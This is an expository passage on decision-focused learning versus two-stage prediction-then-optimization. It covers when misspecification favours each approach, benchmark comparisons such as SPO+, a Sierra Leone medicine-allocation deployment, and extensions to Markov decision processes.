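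That driver also has to act on the noisy forecasts, because the estimator needs the cost of the decision that each sampled forecast leads to. A log of trips chosen in some other way does not directly provide this. Even if the forecast for B is already correct at 9, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the driver take route A on 16 percent of training days, which adds one minute to each of those trips. With the full cost vector, the same experiments can run on a computer instead of on the road.

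## When does training for the decision beat fitting the data first?

Decision-focused training takes more computation than ordinary regression, so it is worth using only if it leads to better decisions. It can do so when the model is too simple to match the data. When the model can represent the true relationship, two-stage training, which fits the data first, makes better use of the same data and usually leads to better decisions.

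### A straight line through five points

Suppose a driver's forecast must be a straight line in a single feature x, which takes the values 0 to 4 equally often. The table shows how much more route B actually costs than route A, and the difference that each of two possible lines predicts.

| x | True difference (B minus A) | −2.3 + 2.2x | −1 + 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −2.3 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
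| 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.5 | 5 |

The driver should take B only when x is 0. The first line is the least-squares fit, with a total squared error of 31.3. But it is negative at x = 1, so the driver takes B there and loses 0.5. The second line has a larger total squared error, 36.25, but never leads to a wrong choice.

The mistake occurs because the true difference jumps between x = 0 and x = 1 and then stays flat, which a straight line cannot follow. The 10 at x = 4 has no effect on the mistake, because the least-squares forecast at x = 1 is a weighted average of the five true values, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 from x = 0 to x = 4.

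With more data of the same kind, least squares would still give the same line, and the driver would keep losing an average of 0.1 per trip. Decision-focused training can reduce that loss to zero, because any rising line that crosses zero between x = 0 and x = 1 gives the right choices. But a richer model would also solve the problem, without training on decisions. With enough data, a separate average for each value of x gives the right choice everywhere.

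### Why accurate fitting learns faster in linear problems

Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, study the case where the model class does contain the truth. They compare least squares with direct training, which minimizes the average decision loss on the training data.

In their simplest example, the decision z lies between −1 and 1 and incurs a loss of Y·z. The feature X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y equals X plus noise with standard deviation σ. The best decision is therefore 1 when X is negative and −1 when it is positive. The model forecasts Y as X − θ, so it only has to learn the threshold θ, whose true value is zero. A wrong threshold raises the average loss by θ²/2.

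Least squares estimates θ from the average difference between X and Y. With n observations, the estimate's error has variance σ²/n, so the expected loss is σ²/(2n). In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, the loss from direct training shrank roughly as n^(−0.67). At these rates, eight times as much data divides the least-squares loss by eight but the direct-training loss by only about four.

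Direct training learns more slowly because few observations help it choose between nearby thresholds. Moving the threshold from 0 to θ changes the decision only for the roughly nθ/2 observations between them. The move raises the true loss by θ²/2, while the noise in the measured increase is about σ√(2θ/n). Training can reliably reject a threshold only when the true increase exceeds this noise, which requires θ to be at least of order n^(−1/3). The resulting loss is of order n^(−2/3), in line with the simulations. Least squares, in contrast, uses all n observations to estimate the same θ.

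The difference is clearest without noise, when least squares can recover θ exactly from a single observation, while direct training can only place the threshold somewhere between the two observations on either side of zero. Liu describes this as filtering. Turning costs into decisions removes much of the information in the data, which helps focus the fit on what matters when the model is misspecified but wastes data when the model is right.

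### The margin condition

How large the difference is depends on how often the best decision is a close call. For features x, let Δ(x) be the gap in expected cost between the best corner of the feasible set and the next best. The margin condition of Hu and colleagues limits how often this gap is small:

P(0 < Δ(X) ≤ δ) ≤ (γδ/B)^α for every δ > 0.

B is the largest possible length of a decision, γ is a constant, and the exponent α describes how rare small gaps are. Every problem satisfies the condition with α = 0, so that case imposes no restriction. In the threshold example, Δ(X) is the distance from X to zero (up to a constant factor), so halving δ halves the probability of a gap that small, and α is 1, as is typical with continuous features. In the five-point example, the gap is never below 0.5, so the condition holds for every α.

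Hu and colleagues prove that, when the model is well specified, the excess loss (the expected cost above that of the best possible policy) shrinks at least as fast as the rates in the table below, which omit logarithmic factors.

| α | Direct training | Two-stage training | Data needed to cut the bound tenfold (direct, two-stage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times, 100 times |
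| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) | 32 times, 10 times |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) | 22 times, 4.6 times |
| General | n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) | n^(−(1+α)/2) | |

The two-stage rate, n^(−(1+α)/2), comes from multiplying the probability that a forecast error can change the decision by the size of the resulting loss. A typical forecast error is of order n^(−1/2), so it can change the decision only where the gap is about that small or smaller. By the margin condition, the gap is that small with a probability of order n^(−α/2). When the decision does change, the loss is also at most of order n^(−1/2).

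Hu and colleagues show that no algorithm can beat direct training's slower rate by more than logarithmic factors if it assumes only that the best policy is among those the model can produce. Two-stage training makes the stronger assumption that the model class contains the true average costs. Its faster rate requires that this assumption is correct and that a model which is accurate on average is not badly wrong at particular feature values. This second requirement holds for linear models under mild conditions.

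Hu and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated routes through a 5-by-5 grid, where average costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five features. Direct training was too hard to compute, so they used SPO+ instead.

- With a linear model that included all the right polynomial terms, least squares made better decisions.
- With a linear model that used only the five raw features, SPO+ made better decisions, though they were still poor.
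- With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate almost any smooth curve, least squares did nearly as well as with the correct polynomial, and better than SPO+.

The flexible model matters most in practice, since nobody knows the right polynomial terms in advance. But the theory does not cover SPO+. Hu and colleagues also had to switch to an approximate training procedure for the kernel model with more than 500 examples, so part of the gap at those sizes may come from incomplete optimization.

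### Maximum likelihood and smooth costs

Linear problems are special because the best decision jumps from one corner of the feasible region to another. Elmachtoub and colleagues (2023) compare two-stage and integrated training on problems where the cost is nonlinear and the best decision changes smoothly. The model is a family of probability distributions with parameters θ. Two-stage training chooses the θ that makes the observed data most probable (maximum likelihood). Integrated training chooses the θ whose decision has the lowest average cost on the same data.

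If the family contains the true distribution, the excess loss of both methods shrinks like 1/n, but two-stage training has the better constant. In large samples, its excess loss is no more likely than that of integrated training to exceed any given threshold. This property, called first-order stochastic dominance, implies that its average loss and its risk of a very large loss are also no higher. The result extends to problems with constraints and with features.

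The proof rests on a classical fact about maximum likelihood. Let θ₀ be the true parameter and θ̂ an estimate. The expected cost is at its minimum at θ₀, so its slope there is zero, and for small errors

excess loss ≈ ½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀),

where the matrix H describes how steeply the cost rises in each direction. The excess loss is therefore a squared estimation error that gives more weight to the directions that matter for the decision. Integrated training might seem to have an advantage here, since it takes those weights into account. But by the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible large-sample variance in every direction at once. No choice of weights can favour the other method.

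The newsvendor problem with exponential demand shows the size of the effect. Losses here are in units of the cost per copy times mean demand. If the price is four times the cost, a seller who estimates mean demand by maximum likelihood from n past days loses about 0.96/n compared with a seller who knows it. Integrated training picks the order that would have earned the most on those days, which is roughly the 75th percentile of past demand. It loses about 1.5/n, so it needs 56 percent more data to do as well, because the percentile depends mainly on how many past demands fell above or below the order. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of past demand, which also uses the size of each one.

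These are large-sample results, so they do not conflict with the small-sample gains from operational statistics.

If the family does not contain the true distribution, the order reverses. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, each method's excess loss approaches a limit that may be above zero, and that this limit is never higher for integrated training than for two-stage training. The table shows what happens with unlimited data when the seller assumes exponential demand but demand is actually spread evenly between zero and twice its mean.

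| Price divided by cost | Two-stage order (times mean demand) | Best order (times mean demand) | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.60 | Less than 0.01% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 5.8% |

Integrated training finds the best order at every price by setting the "mean" to whatever value produces that order. The two-stage seller's model is equally wrong in all three rows, but the error is expensive in only one. The seller could not learn whether the error is expensive from a statistical test that rejects the exponential distribution.

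### Degrees of misspecification

Taken together, these results imply an abrupt switch. Two-stage training wins if the model is exactly right, and integrated training wins in the long run if the model's error affects the decision at all, however slightly. Since hardly any model is exactly right, this could suggest always using integrated training. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, replace the switch with a gradual comparison. They expand the excess loss into three terms:

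excess loss ≈ κ + L/√n + Q/n.

κ is the loss that remains with unlimited data, while L and Q vary with the sample. Integrated training is at least as good as two-stage training on both κ and L, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit". Its κ is the lowest that any member of the family can achieve. Its L is zero because it settles at a minimum of the expected cost, where small errors in θ have no first-order effect. Two-stage training generally settles where the cost has a slope, so small errors in θ raise or lower the loss. These changes average out to zero, so the second benefit makes the loss less variable without lowering its average.

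The third term can favour either method, but favours two-stage training when the model is nearly right. Two-stage training can then also have a lower risk of extremely large losses, even if its κ is slightly higher.

For a nearly correct model, we can estimate how much data integrated training needs before it overtakes. Let k be the extra permanent loss from two-stage training, and let the remaining average losses be v₁/n for two-stage training and v₂/n for integrated training. The two totals are equal when

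n = (v₂ − v₁)/k.

In the exponential example, v₂ − v₁ is about 0.54. If demand departs slightly from exponential and this costs the two-stage seller 0.01 a day, integrated training does better than two-stage training after about 54 days of data. If it costs 0.001 a day, that takes about 540 days. The simulations of directed regression followed the same pattern.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, analyse the region around this crossover. As a mathematical device, they let the model's error shrink as the dataset size n grows, so it stays comparable with the sampling noise, which is of order n^(−1/2). They also include a third method, sample average approximation, which uses no model and picks the decision with the lowest average cost on the data.

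If the model's error shrinks faster than the noise, two-stage training has the lowest loss, followed by integrated training and then the model-free method. If it shrinks more slowly, the order reverses. When the two are the same size, no method always has the lowest loss: two-stage training has the lowest variance, the model-free method has the lowest bias, and integrated training is between them on both. Integrated training had the lowest loss in simulations of a newsvendor with several products, but Lan and colleagues tried only two kinds of model error.

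They also identify errors that do almost no harm. Suppose the model is a bell curve with unknown mean and a variance of 1, and the true density is slightly tilted to the right. The true distribution is no longer a bell curve, but to a first approximation the tilt has the same effect as a small increase in the mean. Maximum likelihood therefore estimates a slightly higher mean, and the resulting bias in the decision is negligible compared with the noise. This holds for any smooth cost function that satisfies their assumptions.

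### When perfect averages are not enough

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) describes how a two-stage model that predicts the exact mean of every unknown quantity can still lead to very bad decisions if the objective multiplies two correlated unknowns. This failure does not come from limited data or from a model that cannot fit the data.

Suppose the cost of each option is a quantity times a unit price. For option A, the quantity is 10 and the price 0 on half of all days, and the reverse on the other half. For option B, both are always 4.9. Option A therefore never costs anything, while B always costs 24.01. But A's mean quantity and mean price are both 5, so the solver multiplies these means, estimates A's cost as 25, and chooses B. With many such choices, the ratio between the two-stage cost and the best possible cost can grow without limit.

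The error comes from the covariance in the identity

E[quantity × price] = E[quantity] × E[price] + Cov(quantity, price).

For option A, the covariance is −25, which can't be calculated from the two means. If the multiplied unknowns are independent given the features, the covariance is zero and two-stage training with means is optimal, as it is for linear costs. Otherwise, decision-focused training can correct the error by changing the forecasts. For example, it can train the model to forecast a quantity of 0 and a price of 1 for option A, which gives the right product even though both forecasts are wrong.

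Cameron and colleagues simulated a company that must choose one of 20 sites from which to serve 20 customers. A hidden factor, such as bad weather, affected both demand and the travel times to half of the sites. Decision-focused training matched the best achievable result at every level of correlation between demand and travel time. Two-stage training did equally well without correlation, but fell further behind as a positive correlation grew, because it underestimated the cost of the affected sites and tended to choose one of them. With a negative correlation, it overestimated their cost but still tended to choose the right site, so the gap changed little.

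Averaging the product of demand and travel time, instead of averaging each separately, gave the best achievable result in this simulation. A two-stage method therefore works here too, as long as it predicts the quantity that appears in the objective. Cameron and colleagues found published studies of bus routes, ride sharing and freight that multiply separate predictions without accounting for weather or season, but they had no data to measure how much this worsens the results.

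Decision-focused training cannot always make up for a poor choice of what to predict. In another example from the same paper, two events happen together or not at all, and the best plan is safe in both cases but disastrous if only one event happens. The predictor outputs one probability for each event, and the solver treats the events as independent. Any forecast that allows for both cases also gives some probability to only one event happening, so the solver never chooses the best plan. The predictor would need to output joint probabilities for the solver to choose it.

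### How to tell which case applies

The first thing to check is whether the unknowns enter the objective linearly, in which case the solver needs only their means. If they don't, it may need the mean of a product, a quantile or a whole distribution. Estimating a whole distribution for every set of features is hard, and Hu and colleagues suggest that training for the decision may be more practical in such problems.

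The next step is to look at the forecast errors near the points where the best decision changes. Errors that average to zero there are probably noise, which more data will reduce, but errors that keep the same sign at the same feature values suggest that the model has the wrong shape. In the five-point example, the least-squares line is too low at x = 0 and 1, too high at x = 2 and 3, and too low again at x = 4. Only the error at x = 1 changes a decision. If few cases fall near the points where the best decision changes, even a clear pattern of errors may do little harm.

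Learning curves give more direct evidence. They show how each method's decision loss on unseen examples changes as the training set grows. If the two-stage loss levels off while the decision-focused loss keeps falling, the model is probably misspecified in a way that affects decisions. If both are still falling and two-stage training is ahead, sampling noise is the main problem. In either case, some loss remains if the features do not fully determine the costs, so the level of one curve means little without the other.

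If the two-stage curve levels off, a more flexible model is worth trying before a different loss, since it may remove the error. Sometimes this is not possible, for example because a hospital or bank needs a small decision tree that its staff can follow. Direct training then has an advantage, because with enough data it approaches the best policy such a model can produce. Hu, Kallus and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contextual Linear Optimization with Bandit Feedback* that the margin condition speeds up this convergence even when the model cannot produce an optimal policy. The best policy it can produce may still be poor, as it was for the model with five raw features on the 5-by-5 grid.

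## How much do decisions improve in benchmarks and in use?

Theory predicts when decision-focused training should outperform two-stage training, but experiments are needed to measure the improvement. In simulations where the predictor is too simple for the data, decisions often clearly improve. The improvement is less consistent across a wider range of problems, and some decision-focused methods do worse than two-stage training. In Sierra Leone, a medicine-allocation system that includes decision-focused training appears to have increased the use of medicines, but most of the benefit probably comes from other parts of the system.

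### Making a linear model gradually worse

Elmachtoub and Grigas ran their main experiment on the 5-by-5 grid of one-way streets that later studies adopted. Each example has five features, and the cost of street j is

cost = [(zⱼ + 3)^deg + 1] × noise,

where zⱼ is the sum of a random subset of the features, divided by √5. The noise is either absent or a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

The predictor is linear, so it fits worse as the degree rises. For a typical street, zⱼ has a standard deviation of about 0.7. When zⱼ rises from 0 to 0.7, the average cost rises by 18 percent if the degree is 1, but more than fivefold if it is 8.

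Elmachtoub and Grigas compared SPO+ with three kinds of two-stage training: a linear model that minimizes squared error, one that minimizes absolute error, and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each street. They repeated each setting 50 times, each time with new true relationships, and measured the decision loss on 10,000 new examples as a share of the cost of the best routes.

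At degrees 1 and 2, the three linear models performed about equally well, though least squares did slightly better when the costs were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ was generally best with 100 or 1,000 training examples. With 5,000 examples, the random forests performed about as well as SPO+.

With 1,000 examples at degrees 6 and 8, SPO+ did clearly better than random forests and the absolute-error model, which did about equally well, and random forests beat least squares. High degrees produce a few enormous costs, which least squares fits at the expense of everything else. Absolute error is less sensitive to these outliers, even though it ignores the routes. Some of SPO+'s lead over least squares is therefore probably due to outliers, but its lead over absolute error must have another cause.

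With enough data, a flexible predictor can remove the advantage of decision-focused learning, as happened with the random forests and with the kernel model of Hu and colleagues. Elmachtoub and Grigas used standard settings for the forests, so tuned forests might have matched decision-focused learning with less data.

The simulated noise also suits SPO+, because it has the symmetry that real travel times often lack.

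In a second experiment, an investor chooses among 50 assets, with a limit on the portfolio's variance. The pattern was similar, but SPO+ pulled ahead only at higher degrees. The degrees in the two experiments are not comparable, because even degree 16 in the portfolio formula produces a much gentler curve than degree 8 does for the streets. In the portfolio formula, an increase of one standard deviation in the features raises a typical expected return from 0.10 to 0.135 at degree 1 and to about 0.19 at degree 16.

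### Eleven methods on seven problems

Mandi and colleagues compared two-stage training with ten decision-focused methods, nine of which appeared in earlier sections. The tenth, HSD, is an alternative to Wilder and colleagues' quadratic smoothing for differentiating through a linear program solver. The table summarizes the results.

| Problem | Predictor | Best decision-focused methods | Weakest decision-focused methods | Two-stage training |
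|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes on a 5-by-5 grid | Linear | SPO+ at degrees 1 and 2, I-MLE at 4, Fenchel–Young at 6 and 8 | HSD at most degrees, pairwise-difference at 8 | Best at degree 1, level with SPO+ at 2 |
| Portfolio | Linear | SPO+ at most degrees; contrastive and pairwise losses at 16 | Black-box interpolation, I-MLE, Fenchel–Young, quadratic smoothing | Close to the best |
| Warcraft paths | Convolutional network | Listwise at most map sizes, SPO+ and contrastive close behind | Fenchel–Young, pairwise | Far behind every method tested |
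| Job scheduling | Linear | SPO+, Fenchel–Young, I-MLE, contrastive, pairwise-difference | Listwise, pairwise, quadratic smoothing, HSD | In the middle |
| Knapsack | Linear | Quadratic smoothing at the smallest capacity, black-box interpolation at the others | Fenchel–Young, contrastive and ranking losses at large capacities | Behind at least five methods |
| Matching papers | Network with one hidden layer | I-MLE and quadratic smoothing in two of three versions | Contrastive in one version | Level with most methods in two of three versions |
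| Choosing a subset | Linear | I-MLE and quadratic smoothing, by a small margin | Black-box interpolation | Not tested |

The scheduling problem uses Irish electricity prices from 2011 to 2013. The planner assigns 10, 15 or 20 jobs to three machines, aiming to run them when power is cheap. The knapsack problem uses the same prices to generate the values of 48 items. The matching problem resembles Wilder and colleagues' citation task, but it sets minimum shares for pairs from the same field and pairs from different fields. The subset problem provides only examples of correct selections, so a two-stage model has no costs to learn.

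No method was best on every problem. SPO+ was the most dependable, and the other methods often failed for reasons specific to the problem. For example, the four methods that did badly on portfolios did so because they were designed for linear constraints, while the limit on variance is quadratic. Quadratic smoothing and HSD train on a relaxed problem that allows fractional decisions. This works for the knapsack, where the relaxed solution is close to the real one, but Mandi and colleagues suggest that the relaxed problem is a poor guide to scheduling. The listwise and pairwise losses did better than two-stage training at some points during training on scheduling, but their performance never stabilized.

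Decision-focused training succeeded most clearly on the Warcraft maps, where the decision loss of two-stage training grew with the size of the map. Mandi and colleagues attribute this growth to larger maps having more squares on which an error of a given size can change the path. Misspecification is a less obvious explanation here than on the grid, because the visible terrain determines the cost of each square and an image network should be able to recognize terrain. The theory in the previous section is of little help in understanding a large network trained on a limited number of images.

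The rankings of methods in the matching results are hard to interpret. Every method lost more than 80 percent of the value of the best matching, and the dataset contains only 27 separate matching problems.

The same method can also perform differently between studies. The contrastive loss beat two-stage training at every knapsack capacity in Mulamba and colleagues' tests, but did poorly at large capacities in the later benchmark. Several researchers worked on both studies, so the data or the tuning is a more likely cause than rival authors favouring their own methods.

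Decision-focused training can also fail to help when data is scarce. Mandi and colleagues describe an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, on learning which delivery routes a company preferred. In that study, decision-focused training had no advantage over two-stage training, which the researchers attributed to having fewer than 200 training examples.

### Tuning and computing time

For each method, including two-stage training, Mandi and colleagues searched over a grid of settings and kept the combination with the lowest decision loss on validation data. The two-stage baseline therefore uses some information about decisions, even though its training loss does not, which makes it stronger than a model chosen for accuracy alone.

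The size of the hyperparameter search varied greatly between methods. Two-stage training and SPO+ needed only a learning rate, chosen from eight values. I-MLE has three further settings, which brings its full grid to 576 combinations. A larger search gives a method more chances to do well, but it also takes more computation, which a practitioner may not have.

On the scheduling problem, SPO+, black-box interpolation, I-MLE and Fenchel–Young took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data as two-stage training. The commercial solver Gurobi takes about 0.1 seconds to solve one of the hardest schedules, compared with 0.001 seconds for a knapsack. At 0.1 seconds per solver call, with 500 days of training data and 100 passes per run, testing eight learning rates for SPO+ takes about 11 hours of total solver time, with one call per example. Testing 576 combinations for I-MLE, which makes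 two calls per example, takes about 67 days, though the runs can be done in parallel.

The contrastive and ranking losses, which mostly rely on stored solutions, were much faster. The contrastive loss also matched SPO+ on most problems, so Mandi and colleagues suggest it for problems where repeated solving would take too long. Decision-focused learning can avoid the hundredfold slowdown, since LAVA and WISE train without a solver.

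### How the tests favour one method or another

Five of the seven benchmark problems use linear predictors. For the grid problem, Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose a linear predictor to test the methods when predictions are imperfect. This is a reasonable way to study misspecification, but it doesn't show how often misspecification matters in practice.

The grid, portfolio and subset data are entirely synthetic, and the knapsack data combine real prices with artificial weights and noise. Simulations let researchers vary one factor at a time, as Elmachtoub and Grigas did with the degree. But researchers also choose the noise, the features and the amount of data, and each choice can favour a particular method.

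The spread of results can also be misleading. For most problems, Mandi and colleagues repeated training ten times from different initial weights on the same data, so the spread shows how much the outcome depends on initialization but not how much it would change with another dataset. The 50 repetitions by Elmachtoub and Grigas are more informative about variation between datasets, because each used new data and a new true relationship.

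Both studies measure decisions against perfect hindsight, which no predictor can achieve when costs are noisy. Suppose the average loss is 12 percent of the best possible cost with two-stage training, 10 percent with decision-focused training and 9 percent with a perfect forecast of the mean. Decision-focused training removes only a sixth of the measured loss, but two thirds of the part that a better predictor could remove. In a simulation, researchers know the true mean, so they can also report the loss from forecasting it perfectly, but this is usually impossible with real data.

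Researchers who introduce a method tend to understand its settings better than those of competing methods. Shared software makes it easier to check whether this affected the results. The PyEPO library, for example, implements several decision-focused methods with a common interface for testing them on different datasets. Mandi and colleagues also published their code, data and chosen settings. Other researchers can use these resources to repeat a comparison with different predictors or a larger search over settings, but this does not make the test problems more realistic.

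### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Field evidence avoids some of these problems. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps Sierra Leone's government distribute free medicines and medical supplies to pregnant women and young children. Deliveries are quarterly, so a clinic that receives too little may run out while another has a surplus. Officials previously used an Excel tool that forecast demand from the average of the last three months. They estimated that about 42 percent of facilities' requests went unfulfilled.

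For each product, the new system chooses how much to send to each facility so as to minimize the expected unmet demand:

E[Σₙ max(demandₙ − allocationₙ − stockₙ, 0)],

subject to the total supply. A random forest forecasts demand. It learns from many facilities and products at once, which helps where records are sparse. Chung and colleagues also add artificial training examples based on local population estimates, because poorer areas often have less reliable data.

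The decision-focused part adjusts the weights of the training examples. The system first trains an ordinary forest and computes the allocation that its predictions would produce. It then gives more weight to examples from facilities that this allocation would leave short, and trains the forest again. Chung and colleagues derive the weights from an approximation to the decision loss. The training loss is still a form of weighted squared error, so the method works with standard software and needs no solver inside the training loop. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (2022) tested an earlier version on historical data for eight medicines at 1,040 facilities.

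In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in five of the country's 16 districts, selected through a randomized schedule. The other 11 kept the standard procedure. The government had already fixed their supplies, so the system could not improve its results by taking medicines from them. Local planners could override the system's recommendations but mostly followed them.

Nobody recorded how many patients left without medicine, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption, the amount that facilities gave to patients. If demand is fixed and facilities do not waste medicine, each extra unit consumed reduces unmet demand by one unit. The analysis covered 312 facilities in the five districts and 746 comparison facilities elsewhere. It used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison facilities and earlier quarters so that both groups have similar trends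 before the deployment, then compares how much each group changed afterwards.

The estimated increase was 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 34 percent, calculated from the standard error. This interval may be too narrow because the analysis uses facilities as its units, although the government assigned the system to whole districts. Facilities in the same district can share a disease outbreak or a delivery delay, and only five districts received the system.

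Chung and colleagues standardized each product's consumption by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged across products. The 19 percent is the increase in this average, which may differ from the percentage increase in the number of items dispensed.

Other analyses gave similar results. Ordinary difference-in-differences and a comparison of facilities near district borders both gave 21 percent. Another analysis compared products that the system allocated with products that it did not, so it could include the nationwide rollout in the third quarter. It gave 18 percent. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on one choice of comparison group. Stockouts fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

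### How much of the gain came from decision-focused training?

The field comparison cannot isolate the effect of decision-focused training, because the five districts also received a new forecasting model, population data, automatic error checks, a new optimizer and direct allocation to facilities at the same time. No district used the same system without decision-focused training.

Chung and colleagues made this comparison on historical data before the deployment. They reported how much their system reduced unmet demand relative to each alternative. The table converts their figures to a common scale, with the Excel tool at 100.

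| Allocation method | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2.0 |
| Same system without decision-focused training | 2.1 |
| Allocation by population | 2.7 |
| Separate demand distribution for each facility and product | 11 |
| Three-month average with the new optimizer | 17 |
| Existing decision-focused forest method | 25 |
| Excel tool | 100 |

Decision-focused training reduced unmet demand by 5 percent compared with the same system without it. This accounts for only about 0.1 points of the 98-point reduction in unmet demand between the Excel tool and the full system. Allocating supplies by population, with no machine learning, achieved nearly all of that reduction. The improvement from decision-focused training could still matter to patients, and reweighting the data takes little extra work.

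The existing decision-focused method did much worse than ordinary training of the new system. Chung and colleagues think the existing method fell short because it could not share information across facilities. In this case, making good use of scarce data mattered far more than matching the training loss to the decision.

The historical test estimated demand from consumption, which understates demand wherever a facility ran out of stock. It also assumed unusually small supplies to make the problem harder. Pharmacists often corrected the Excel tool's output by hand, so actual practice was probably better than the tool's score. The shares in the table may therefore not apply to the 19 percent increase in the field.

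A direct test of decision-focused training would need a third group of districts that use the system without it. The test would also have to be much larger than the 2023 trial, where the standard error was already about 40 percent of the estimated effect of the whole system.

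## Does it work for plans over many steps and for models of other agents?

Most of the problems so far involve a single decision, such as a route or a delivery. In a plan over many steps, each action also affects later situations, and the plan may involve people who react to it. Researchers have extended decision-focused training to both cases. In simulations it usually leads to better plans than two-stage training, though the gains are often small compared with the variation between runs. When an opponent responds to the decision, even a perfect forecast may not lead to the best decision unless the solver allows for that response.

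### Why a plan is harder than a single decision

Suppose a firm has one delivery van. Each morning the firm chooses a full schedule, which earns 1.5, or a light one, which earns 1. A full schedule causes a breakdown with probability p, while a light one never does. A broken van spends the next day in the garage, earning nothing, and then returns to work. This is an MDP with two states, working and broken. The discount factor γ is 0.9 per day, and the van starts in working order.

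If p is 0.8, the full schedule earns a discounted total of 8.72 and the light one earns 10. A firm that believes p is 0.2 expects 12.71 from the full schedule, so it chooses that one and earns 1.28 less than it would have with the light one. Any forecast of p above about 0.56 leads the firm to choose the light schedule, which is the right choice.

A forecast of travel times changes how long each route seems to take but not which routes are available, whereas a forecast of p changes which plans seem possible, because it determines how many days the van can spend on the road.

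The data are different too. A navigation company may know how long every road took to drive yesterday, but the firm has only trajectories, which are the states, actions and rewards recorded under its past schedules, so it has to estimate how a new policy would have done. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.2 and the new one takes it with probability 0.4, the weight is 2. The weights multiply across steps, so five such steps give a weight of 32, and a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

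The solver's task is also larger. The van has two states, but a realistic problem can have millions, or a continuous range. The solver may then be a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a neural network and finds only an approximately optimal policy.

### Differentiating through a learned policy

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Learning MDPs from Features*, trained a predictor through such a solver. The predictor uses features of an MDP, such as the terrain of a wildlife park, to predict the MDP's missing rewards or transition probabilities, θ. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy π∗ for the predicted MDP, and importance sampling estimates how well π∗ would do in the real MDP. After training, the predictor has to work on new MDPs for which it has features but no trajectories.

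Write J(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in the predicted MDP. At the best policy, the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. Implicit differentiation of this condition gives

dπ∗/dθ = −(∂²J/∂π²)⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂π∂θ.

The first factor is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply J curves around the best policy. The second describes how a change in the forecast changes the slope of J. The policy must change smoothly with θ, so Wang and colleagues assume that it chooses actions at random or that an added penalty smooths it.

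Both factors involve an average over all possible trajectories, so the method estimates them by sampling trajectories from the predicted MDP. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimates of the second derivatives are unbiased. The final gradient may still be biased, because the inverse of an unbiased estimate is generally biased.

The Hessian is also too large to invert. A policy network with 10,000 weights has a Hessian with 100 million entries. The fastest approximation replaces it with a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which ignores the curvature. A better one adds a correction built from the k sampled trajectories, and an algebraic identity then reduces the work to inverting a k-by-k matrix. Wang and colleagues tried both approximations with two definitions of the best policy, one based on return and the other on the Bellman error. The Bellman error is the difference between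 an action's estimated value and the sum of its reward and the discounted value of what follows.

They tested the method on three synthetic problems: crossing a grid with hidden cliffs, finding poachers' snares at 20 sites, and choosing which of five tuberculosis patients to visit each day. The table shows average estimated returns over 30 runs. The paired figures are for the return and Bellman versions.

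| Problem | Policy behind the training data | Two-stage | Identity Hessian | Corrected Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Random | −12.0 ± 1.3 | −11.7, −9.6 | −11.2, −11.3 |
| Grid | Near-optimal | 4.2 ± 0.8 | 5.7, 4.6 | 5.5, 4.8 |
| Snares | Random | 0.8 ± 0.3 | −0.1, 0.7 | 1.2, 1.5 |
| Snares | Near-optimal | 3.7 ± 0.3 | 3.6, 3.6 | 4.8, 4.3 |
| Tuberculosis | Random | 35.8 ± 1.5 | 38.4, 39.1 | 38.4, 38.6 |
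| Tuberculosis | Near-optimal | 38.7 ± 1.6 | 40.7, 40.8 | 40.8, 41.1 |

With the corrected Hessian, decision-focused training had a higher average than two-stage training in every row. With the identity, it did worse than two-stage training on the snare problem. Most of the gains are no more than about twice the reported spread. The clearest gain is on snares, from 3.7 to 4.8. The scores are also importance-sampling estimates from withheld trajectories. Decision-focused training maximizes the same kind of estimate, so an error in the estimator could favour it.

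### Plans as visit counts

A different description of the MDP makes the solver easier to differentiate. The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair:

y(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state is s and the action is a at time t).

With p at 0.8, the full schedule gives the van 5.81 discounted working days and 4.19 broken ones. They add up to 10, or 1/(1 − γ), as they do for every policy. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a)·y(s, a), which is linear in y. Planning is therefore a linear program: choose y ≥ 0 to maximize this sum, subject to one equation for each state s,

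Σₐ y(s, a) = μ(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′)·y(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the second sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). Visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals from elsewhere. To recover the policy, divide each y(s, a) by the total for its state.

If only the rewards are unknown, planning over many steps is a linear problem with a fixed feasible set, as in earlier sections. The same holds when a system learns a reward function. If the transitions are unknown, the forecast also changes the feasible set.

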